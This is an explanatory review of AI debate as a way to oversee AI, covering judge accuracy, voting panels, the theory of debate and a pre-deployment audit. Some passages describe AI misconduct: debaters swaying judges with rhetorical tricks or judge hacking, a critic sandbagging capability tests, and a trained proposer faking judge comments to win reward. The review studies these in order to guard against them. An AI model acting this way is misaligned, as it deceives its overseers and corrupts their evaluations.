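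Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already sorted judges by prior belief in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which covers COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, people gained less from debate in that study, though they also started from higher accuracy. People may hold firmer views about a pandemic they lived through than about quantum computers. Models with assigned personas did better than both people and models without personas, whereas models with assigned beliefs in the newer study ended close to people's accuracy. How a researcher gives a model its beliefs therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice of model.

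### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Debaters can exploit more than a judge's prior beliefs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone could sway people. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the judge read the debate but not the story.

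The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four tactics:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that opened the case
- padding the argument with extra words
- using technical or legal jargon
- relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma

They applied each tactic equally often to the true and the false accusation, which gave 64 rewritten debates and 4 plain ones. They kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side using the tactic and none towards the other side. The experiment therefore used only tactics that had already worked on a model.

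Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. In the rewritten debates, they chose the side using the tactic about 59% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the tactic had no effect. The 8.6-point shift is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but the experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any one tactic. Of the 196 people who judged a rewritten debate and explained their verdict, 121 (62%) sided with the debater using the tactic.

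Eight of those 196 based their verdict on a contradiction in someone's story. Only two of the eight chose the side using the tactic, compared with 63% of the others. This fits the idea that checking an argument's logic protects a judge, but eight people is a small sample. All eight judged the same story, the one people found easiest, and it may simply have contained the clearest contradictions.

People who relied on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason, but they still chose the side using the tactic in 31 of 45 cases. People who correctly identified which side was using a tactic were less likely to choose that side, but they were no more accurate. That makes sense, because that side was right half the time.

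People were also more accurate when the true accusation came first, at 63% compared with 41%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order never changed within a story. There were only four stories, so the true accusation may have come first in the easier ones.

A more important limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or the padding, as debate relies on an opponent to do. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, in which judges hear only one side. The results show that style can sway people who read both sides, but not that debate protects them less than consultancy would.

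Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as researchers have proposed for courts. The judge would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict. They have not yet tested the checklist in AI debates.

### Combining several verdicts

If one person is easily swayed, several people might correct each other's errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had already judged the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never spoke to each other. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain from before to after the debate was significant under both voting methods (*p* = 0.028).

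Most of the rise came from the debates, not the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individual accuracy rose from about 48.5% to 58.6%. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. So voting probably added about four points to an individual's accuracy. The groups also started lower than individuals, because voting makes a group less accurate when its members are wrong more than half the time.

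Weighting votes by confidence changed the net result in just 2 of the 72 groups. Weighting can help only if more confident judges are more often right. They were in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time. A designer would need to check which pattern holds on the task before giving confident judges more weight.

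Small-group discussion after a debate was not a good substitute for voting. People's accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by about five points.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues built most of their model panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the wrong broader belief to a bare majority of the copies in half the panels and to a bare minority in the other half.

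| Panel of three copies | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5 | 55.3 |

Neither gain was significant, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. But voting could do little in this design, because if two of three copies start with the wrong belief and the debate doesn't change it, the vote will be wrong too.

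Making the copies discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right. When the copies did not have to agree, 25.8% of correct minority judges in panels of three abandoned their answer, while only 17.7% of mistaken ones corrected theirs.

Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). But their accuracy was 61.3% before the debate, so the net gain was three points. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so it is impossible to say whether the mix of models was responsible. The researchers didn't test voting with mixed panels, although it was their best method for human judges.

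### Why shared mistakes limit voting

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*SLMJURY*, 2026) tested small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

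They explain this with a formula for correlated errors. Suppose a panel has *K* judges, each judge is wrong with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

When *ρ* is 0, the variance shrinks as the panel grows. When *ρ* is 1, a large panel varies as much as one judge, because all its members are right or wrong together. With three judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.03 if *ρ* is 0 and 0.09 if *ρ* is 1.

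This formula doesn't give the error rate of the majority verdict, which also depends on how the errors coincide. A simple model makes that calculation possible. Suppose that with probability *ρ* all the judges give the same verdict, as if one judge had decided for everyone, and that otherwise they decide independently. The majority of three judges is then wrong with probability

*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)(3*ε*² − 2*ε*³).

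| Correlation between errors | One judge wrong (%) | Majority of three wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

In this model, adding judges can't bring the error rate below *ρε*. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, going from three judges to seven lowers the error rate from 6.4% to 5.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. Replacing a judge with one that makes different mistakes would help more than adding another copy of the same judge.

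The best panel of Laddha and colleagues was wrong 10.4% of the time. A panel of equally accurate but independent judges would have been wrong about 3% of the time, so under this simple model the correlation was about 0.95. Some of that correlation may come from the answer key. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, six different judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they reasoned step by step, even though they could see the reference answers. If a program had marked many of their correct verdicts as wrong, the judges would seem to share mistakes they hadn't made.

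These judges also had an easier job than debate judges, who have no reference answer. The formula still applies to debates, but the correlation could be higher or lower.

### Diverse juries and judge hacking

Correlated errors matter more when debaters try to exploit them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a diverse jury might reduce judge hacking. An argument that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies, so a jury of seven copies adds little protection. A debater facing seven different models needs an argument that fools at least four of them.

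The argument is plausible, but a panel whose verdicts are diverse on ordinary debates may not stay that way once debaters are trained against it. A debater rewarded according to the panel's verdict will learn whatever persuades most of its members. If they all prefer long or authoritative speeches, the debater can learn to exploit that preference, even if the members disagree on many other questions. The experiments of Carro and colleagues can't settle this because their debaters argued fixed statements and did not learn from the verdicts.

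To test directly whether diversity protects against judge hacking, researchers could train some debaters against a mixed panel and others against the same number of copies of that panel's best member. If diversity does protect, the mixed panel should accept fewer wrong answers late in training, not only at the start.

### Training a model to judge

Another option is to train a model specifically for judging, so that it checks an argument step by step and then commits to a verdict. Some of the earlier evidence supports this. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the judges that gained from a critic were the ones that kept checking for themselves. On the board-game puzzles, judges that fell back on answering "unknown" missed answers that could be worked out from the rules. But those results compare existing models and don't show that training a judge to behave differently would make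 it more accurate. When Anthropic trained a judge on debates in 2023, the judge's accuracy did not significantly improve.

Step-by-step checking doesn't help every judge on every task. Laddha and colleagues had 13 models give verdicts both in one word and after long reasoning. On mathematics, eight models did better with one-word verdicts, while on general reasoning, eight did better after reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to, but Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 91.3% to 79.5% on competition mathematics.

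The mathematics result is probably weak evidence about debate. A judge with a reference answer can compare two numbers, and a long chain of reasoning only adds chances to go wrong, but a debate judge has no reference answer. Skill at judging also may not transfer between tasks, which matters more for debate. Phi-4 was the best of 16 models at marking answers right or wrong but only ninth at rating conversations, where a version of Phi-4 trained to reason came first.

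Training a judge to be decisive is riskier than training it to check steps, because a model can learn to say "unknown" less often without getting better at finding the answer. In the human results, consultancy similarly made people more confident but no more accurate.

To separate the two habits, researchers could train four versions of one model on the same debates. Two would learn to check each step and two would not. Within each pair, researchers would reward one version for committing to an answer and the other for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. A fifth version, trained only on the questions and correct answers, would show how much of any improvement comes from getting better at solving the problems.

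All five would then judge debates on a new kind of task. The debates would include some planted false objections, and the correct verdict would be "unknown" in a fixed share of cases. A good judge should give fewer mistaken "unknown" verdicts without missing the correct ones. The best versions should then face debaters that train against them, because debaters may more easily learn to fool a judge that always checks arguments in the same way.

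## Whether one debate design can serve every capability level

Newer models will soon replace both the judge and the debaters, and the designer will have to decide how much of the protocol to keep. "One design for every level" could mean a single fixed protocol, down to its instructions and word limits. It could also mean one template, such as a proposer, a critic and a judge, with adjustable settings such as the number of rounds. The alternative to both is to use different protocols at different levels, perhaps assigning positions to weaker debaters and letting stronger ones choose their own.

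The theorems about debate support an adjustable template better than a fixed protocol, although people who favour a single design can appeal to the theory.

### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge for which optimal debate play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge can be a fast, simple program with far less power than solving these problems requires.

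One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. These two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

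The theorem requires both debaters to play perfectly, with as much computation as they need, and the judge to make no mistakes. The judge is chosen to fit each problem, so the theorem doesn't show that one judge suits every problem or that any person or language model would be good enough. The number of speeches may also grow with the size of the question, so the length of the debate still has to be chosen even under these ideal conditions.

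Irving and colleagues say these results are only analogies. They infer that above some threshold of judge performance, the only practical limit is the debaters' ability, so one design could serve ever stronger debaters. They leave open whether human judges are above that threshold. They also warn that when debaters play well but imperfectly, their behaviour depends critically on the judge and the judge's instructions.

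### Obfuscated arguments and the honest debater's work

In the prime-number debate, the opponent has to identify which half contains the error, so it must be able to count primes itself. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can take advantage of this.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The argument is obfuscated if finding the wrong step takes far more work than writing all thousand. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not where the argument fails. If it challenges a step at random, it will almost always pick a sound one and lose. Making the debaters equally strong does not solve this, because the dishonest debater has the easier task.

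In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed how to avoid the problem for some tasks. In their doubly-efficient debate, one side carries out the whole task in writing, the other names a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than the task does, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgment needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

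Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study's methods. The first debater wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

This guarantee needs three things:

- A person with enough time could have checked the entire written record.
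- The debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step.
- Small errors in those predictions can't add up to a large error in the final answer.

In the proof, a number *K* measures the last condition. If every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², so the method saves few of them on tasks where small errors build up.

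A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. With *K* = 1 and the published protocol's constants, the judge would need about 20 million human ratings of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system would need far smaller constants.

Some tasks have no written record that a person could check, however long they spent. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate for a broader class of problems. Guan and Hou later tried this format with very small models. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the format avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem splits into sub-claims stably, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the answer.

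Its guarantee is weaker in two ways. It covers most questions in a collection but not every one. It also ensures only that each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. An honest debater might therefore have to learn a new reply to each new kind of lie.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In their protocol, the first debater splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the second debater can show this and win at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. The debate then repeats on that sub-claim until it reaches a question a person can answer directly.

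Suppose a claim rests on 99 published papers. The table shows how many of the first debater's statements about those papers must be false if the debater's conclusion is false, and how likely one random check is to find a false statement.

| The conclusion holds if | Papers said to support it | False statements needed, at least | Chance of finding one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| most papers support it | 99 | 50 | 51 |
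| most papers support it | 66 | 17 | 26 |
| most papers support it | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| every paper supports it | 99 | 1 | 1 |

The argument in the second row is robust, and a few checks would probably expose a lie. The last two arguments are fragile because a single false statement could support the wrong conclusion.

Fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, measures fragility and equals 1 divided by the chance in the last column. If *ρ* is at most 4 at each of *d* levels, a single debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/4*ᵈ*. With five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. Running about 2,360 debates, each needing one human judgment, would catch the liar 90% of the time. Checking every branch of the argument would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

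They also prove that no protocol can do much better. If *ρ* is 4 at all five levels and the final questions are all different, any method that is right 90% of the time needs at least 819 human judgments. This result holds for each individual problem and, like earlier theory, assumes that the method can learn about human judgment only by asking questions.

This is the strongest theoretical case for a single design. The same rules are close to the best possible on every problem in the class, and the second debater doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. In theory, that debater could therefore be weaker than the critics tested by Elasky and colleagues, which helped only when they recognised wrong answers better than the judge did.

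But the designer still has to set the number of levels and the highest *ρ* to allow. Many useful arguments are fragile, including most proofs and programs. The weather program failed because of one wrong starting value, which random checks would probably have missed. A low limit on *ρ* would rule out such arguments, while a high one would make the debates take more resources. The first debater must also be able to find a stable way to split the problem and answer every sub-claim correctly. The theorem defines the final human answer as correct, so it doesn't cover how to help a judge that makes mistakes.

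### How little the judge has to read

The judge's share of the work can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate a judge must read, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes at most

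log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion. More generally, they show that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

The figure they give for a question a million bits long, around 20 bits however hard the problem, is really the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. The formula's upper limit also depends on the length of the computation, so a trillion steps could require 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

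Almost any model could check one step of this kind. If real debates worked this way, the judge's capability would hardly matter and one protocol could serve nearly every judge. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows exactly which computation to check, and that the judge never misreads anything. A judge that misread each bit 1% of the time would read all 23 correctly in 79% of debates.

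Debates in ordinary language rarely end in such a simple check, and gpt-oss-20B misread even three lines of code. The 2026 paper leaves open whether debates between language models need as few checks as the theory predicts, and what changes when the judge is a model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

### Whether debaters can learn the winning strategy

A winning argument may exist that no model finds in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly analyses debates before a known judge and ignores how the debaters learn. In their setup, questions arrive one at a time, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, and both sides argue. The debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer, and they don't know in advance how the judge decides.

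In this setting, opposed debaters can fail to learn where cooperating ones succeed. In one example, all questions but one have the same known answer, but the proposer must guess which of two arguments will withstand a reply, and guessing right on one question doesn't help with the next. Against a determined opponent, the proposer loses about half of these debates whatever it does.

The answer to the remaining question is unknown until the judge reveals it the first time the question comes up. Cooperating debaters therefore make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters that limit their worst-case losses may be wrong half the time. This seems to be because a proposer could keep guessing on the revealed question and still lose no more than half its debates, which was already its worst case. A sensible model would remember the answer. The theorem shows that limiting worst-case losses doesn't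 guarantee learning, not that opposed debaters usually fail. The result for cooperating debaters also depends on both aiming for the right answer, which an overseer can't assume.

The results on wrong verdicts matter more for choosing a protocol. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where cooperating debaters make at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but with *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner sees the answers, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms.

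Debaters could therefore learn very different things from two judges whose accuracy differs only slightly. A protocol that works in training with an accurate judge might fail with a slightly worse one. These are worst cases, though, and the proposers that Kenton and colleagues trained improved at mathematics despite many wrong verdicts.

### One protocol tested on thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how one fixed debate protocol performs as models become more capable. Thirteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the GPT-4o model then in ChatGPT, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters defended assigned answers over three rounds, and the judge couldn't see any source article. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each.

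Each model received one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The judge wins if it picks the right answer. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' rating is *D*, the formula gives the judge's chance of winning as

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

A judge wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, 64% when rated 100 points higher, and 9% when rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the results of all the pairings.

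They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Their general model is a curve with three parts:

- below a general rating *g*₁, a model is too weak for the game and its rating in the game stays at a minimum;
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line;
- above *g*₂, further ability makes no difference.

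The researchers use a simpler curve when the data show no flat part at one or both ends.

On three of the four datasets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed about level. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat. The researchers expected debaters' ratings to stay level because the two sides oppose each other. A more capable model can make a better case for the wrong answer, but also for the right one.

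Stronger judges generally did better under this protocol, contrary to the "capability inversion" in *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*. The experiment tested only one protocol, so it can't show whether a different one would have suited the weaker judges better. It also used few questions, so the pattern may not hold for other material.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how well debate would work when the strongest debater's general rating is 400 points above the first judge's. They allow oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Even with the best number of stages, they estimate a success rate of 51.7%, which falls towards the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin as the gap grows.

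The weakest and strongest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, so this estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue unchanged for at least another 126 points. It suggests that this protocol may offer little across a wide gap, but it doesn't measure how often debate succeeds there.

### The practical case for each approach

Keeping one protocol makes results comparable across models. If a developer changes both the models and the protocol, and accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, either change could be responsible. A fixed protocol also lets a developer extrapolate from a series of results to stronger models, although the 400-point estimate shows how uncertain that can be.

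Choosing a protocol for each capability level also requires questions with known answers. Tasks beyond human ability have no known answers, so a developer can't check the choice where it matters most. Tests with weak judges on questions that people can answer are a partial substitute, but only if the same pattern holds at higher capability levels.

Trying many protocols can mislead a designer even when the correct answers to the test questions are known. Suppose five protocols are all 65% accurate and the designer tests each on a separate set of 200 questions. Chance alone will make the best one look about four points better than it is, on average. Choosing a separate winner at each capability level would repeat this error.

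The case for adapting the protocol comes from measured differences between judges. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a rebuttal helped the judge only when the judge couldn't reason at length. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a simpler prompt helped one judge but hurt another, so using the same prompt for both would have left at least one of them performing worse than it could have.

Most of these differences are in the settings of a shared template, and they depend more on a judge's habits than on its tier. The best argument for changing the whole structure comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose very weak judges did better when the debaters could change their minds. To show that different levels need different structures, researchers would also have to find that strong judges do better when debaters can't change their minds. For now, an adjustable template fits the evidence better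 than either a fixed protocol or a separate one for each tier.

Choosing a design from measured capability also works only if the models show their real skill. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A critic that hid its ability to find errors would seem no better at finding them than the judge, and the designer might remove it. A debater that seemed weak might get longer speeches or a less careful judge. Choosing settings from the judge's measured behaviour reduces this risk if the judge is a weaker model that developers have more reason to trust, but some risk remains because the debaters' real ability still affects which protocol is safe.

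### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows directly whether the best protocol changes with capability. To find out, researchers would have to run at least two protocols on the same questions, with weaker and stronger judges and with weaker and stronger debaters. They would then test for an interaction, that is, whether the difference between the protocols depends on the models.

The simplest version has two protocols and two judges. These results are invented.

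| | Weaker judge correct (%) | Stronger judge correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rebuttal | 60 | 68 |
| With a rebuttal | 67 | 65 |
| Effect of the rebuttal (points) | +7 | −3 |

The rebuttal raises accuracy by 7 points for one judge and lowers it by 3 for the other, so the better protocol differs between them. The interaction is 7 − (−3), or 10 points. It would also be 10 points if the rebuttal raised accuracy by 12 points for one judge and 2 for the other, but then the same protocol would be better for both. The researchers should therefore report the effect for each judge as well as the interaction.

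An interaction takes a lot of data to detect because it combines the random error of four results. If accuracy is about 65% everywhere and each cell of the table uses its own independent questions, the number of questions needed per cell is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 710.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction of 10 points. The whole experiment would need about 2,850 verdicts. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would require four times as many.

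*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* uses 120 puzzles. With that many questions per cell, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction were at least about 24 points. Running each debate again with the sides swapped wouldn't make up for having so few questions.

Using the same questions in all four cells can reduce the number needed, since some questions are hard under any protocol. If the correlation between verdicts on the same question is 0.5 for every pair of cells, about 360 questions would be enough, with four verdicts on each. The researchers won't know the correlation in advance, so they should estimate it in a small trial.

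Including both weaker and stronger debaters doubles the number of cells to eight. If each cell uses separate questions, about 360 questions per cell would be enough to detect a 10-point interaction between judge and protocol, averaged over the debaters. Detecting a 10-point difference in that interaction between weaker and stronger debaters would take about 1,430 questions per cell, or more than 11,000 verdicts in total.

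If a study uses only one judge at each capability level, an interaction between protocol and level could come from the habits of a single model. Each level needs several judges from different model families, and the analysis should treat them as a sample of possible judges. If judges within a level differ from each other as much as the levels do, a designer should choose the protocol based on the judge's measured habits and ignore its level.

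The questions must also leave both judges room to improve. A judge that is already right 95% of the time can't gain 10 points, so if a protocol helps only the weaker judge, the reason might just be that the stronger one's score had little room to rise. Researchers could avoid this by choosing questions on which both judges start near 65%. But the stronger judge would then need harder questions, and that difference in difficulty could itself explain the result. Testing every judge on both easy and hard questions would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the judge's capability, but it would require a larger experiment.

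## Fitting a debate protocol before and during deployment

Nobody has yet shown which protocol suits which level of capability, but a designer can ask the narrower question of whether debate helps with a particular critic, judge and kind of task. Elasky and colleagues suggest answering it before deployment with an audit on a small set of cases with known answers. The audit tests whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A fuller audit would also help the designer choose the rest of the protocol and compare debate with methods that need fewer resources to reach a verdict.

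### Cases, measurements and a sample of verdicts

The cases should come from the work the system will do, and the answers should be ones the proposer wrote, because wrong answers written for a test can be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

Someone also has to check the labels that mark solutions as right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran an automated review of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and it flagged faults in 57% of them. In one task, the instructions imply that a series from 1 to 10 January has ten entries, but the correct answer under the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. The researchers had earlier found that, after a debate, the judge accepted 90% of the solutions labelled wrong. They now blame such faults for that result, since some of those solutions may have been right.

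The designer then shows the judge each problem and answer, with no arguments, and records whether it accepts the answer. The critic takes the same test. If the critic's macro-F1 is clearly higher than the judge's, the critic can probably help the judge.

An audit needs more cases to detect a smaller improvement. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, and a critique corrects its verdict on 12% of all wrong answers but makes it wrong on another 3%, lowering the acceptance rate to 21%. An audit would need about 145 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If 30% of all answers are wrong, it would need about 480 cases in total. The designer should adjust the prompts on separate cases, perhaps another 100, to avoid inflating the result.

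The next step is to read a sample of verdicts, including correct ones, because a judge can reach a correct verdict by luck. Elasky and colleagues sampled about 20 programming problems from each of four groups: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The model that reviewed their transcripts classified 30 to 75% of the Qwen3-4B judge's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format.

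The reader should look for two faults in the judge. It may repeat what a debater said without checking it, or it may check carefully but use the proposer's mistaken rule. For the second fault, the researchers suggest telling the judge to compare the proposer's account of the problem with the critic's and name the check that would best tell them apart, but they have not tested this instruction.

### From results to choices

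In the table below, "experiment" means published results support the choice, though often from very few models. "Judgment" means the choice is inferred from related results.

| Step | Result | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the labels | Task and label contradict each other | Correct or drop the case | Judgment |
| Measure judge and critic | Critic clearly ahead | Go on to test debate | Experiment (five pairings) |
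| | No clear lead | Try another critic or do without one | Experiment (five pairings) |
| Read verdicts | Judge checks the critic's claims | Keep the judge | Experiment (five pairings) |
| | Judge only summarises them | Change the instructions or the judge and measure again | Judgment |
| Choose positions | Too many possible answers to list | One proposer and a critic that may agree | Experiment (helped three of five pairings) |
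| | Few possible answers | One debater and one possible verdict for each | Judgment |
| Choose evidence | Judge can read the whole source | Show all of it | Experiment (reading comprehension) |
| | Source is too long | Show checked quotations with the text around them | Judgment |
| Choose rounds | Judge checks for itself | Stop after one critique | Experiment (three pairings) |
| | Judge has little room to reason | Let the proposer reply | Experiment (one judge, in training) |
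| Write instructions | Some rules outrank others | Explain when a priority applies | Judgment |
| Compare with baselines | Clear gain that is worth its cost | Use debate | Judgment |
| | Unclear or small gain | Use the judge alone or pay for expert review | Judgment |
| Repeat the audit | Judge accepts more wrong answers | Pause training and return to an earlier version | Judgment |
| | Judge rejects more correct answers | Limit the critic's speeches | Experiment (one judge, in training) |

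Consultancy belongs among the baselines because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The designer should also test the judge with the answer alone, since a consultant's explanation can help the judge. On the grid puzzles of Elasky and colleagues, these explanations cut judges' error rates by 5 to 7 percentage points, while on programming problems they changed them by about two points or less.

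The other essential comparison is between the full debate and a single critique. If the full debate does no better, the extra speeches waste money and may also change the kinds of errors the judge makes. With the Qwen3-4B judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving macro-F1.

### What a useful critic saves

Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and a developer rewards every answer the judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers with or without a critic. Each critique costs 40 cents. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

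| | Judge alone | With a critic that helps | With a critic that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (%) | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 90 | 63 | 90 |
| Correct answers rewarded | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong share of rewarded answers (%) | 12.5 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Spent on critiques | $0 | $400 | $400 |

The helpful critic prevents 27 wrong rewards at about $15 each. The other critic costs just as much and prevents none.

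The developer could have spent the $400 on experts instead. At $8 an answer, they could review 50 of the 720 answers the judge had accepted and would find about six wrong ones. That is much worse than the helpful critic but better than the useless one. Expert review would match the helpful critic only if it cost $1.85 an answer or less.

At the same $8 per label, an audit of 600 cases costs $4,800, which isn't worth spending for 1,000 answers. But critiques for 100,000 answers would cost $40,000, and the audit could keep the developer from wasting all of it.

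In practice, the cost of a verdict varies widely. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a verdict on grid puzzles with the Claude Opus models cost an estimated 43 cents without a critique, 76 cents with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate. With the larger Qwen pairing on programming problems, the corresponding costs were 1.6, 2.1 and 5.9 cents. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the answer.

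Before seeing the results, the designer should write down a rule for when to reject debate. One reasonable rule is to use debate only if even the low end of its estimated improvement is larger than the improvement from spending the same money on expert review. The rule also needs an upper limit on the false positive rate, because the judge can improve a lot and still be poor, as happened with Opus 4.5. If a program can check the answers directly, as with formal proofs, the designer should use the program instead of debate.

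### Repeating the audit

An audit applies only to the models, instructions and tasks it tested, so changing any of them requires a new audit. Testing a new judge takes little work because it can read the saved debates, which is how Elasky and colleagues tested the larger Qwen judge. Testing a new critic takes more work because the critic has to write new speeches.

Training changes the debaters continuously, so auditing only at the start and end isn't enough. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic was already faking comments from the judge less than a third of the way through training. Repeating the audit after every tenth of the run would have caught this fairly early, though that interval is a guess. The audit cases need to stay out of the training data. Each audit should report how often the judge is too trusting and how often it is too suspicious, because a proposer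 gains from the first error and a critic from the second.

### When nobody knows the right answers

Without labels, the audit can't measure the critic's lead or the judge's error rates.

Some parts of it still work without labels. A person can read verdicts to see whether the judge checks claims, plant false objections to see whether it rejects them, and notice when its assessments get shorter, as they did in the run with the fake comments. A rising reward is harder to interpret, since the answers may be improving or the proposer may be fooling the judge.

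For the rest, the designer needs a proxy task that resembles the real one and has known answers. A team that wants to oversee research proposals could use old proposals whose experiments have since been run. Another option is sandwiching, where non-experts judge with a model's help and experts supply the labels. Sandwiching works only while the experts can answer the questions reliably.

Results on a proxy task may not carry over to the real one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in areas such as mathematics, but warn that accuracy there may not extend to questions whose answers nobody can verify. Kenton and colleagues add that in subjective areas a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

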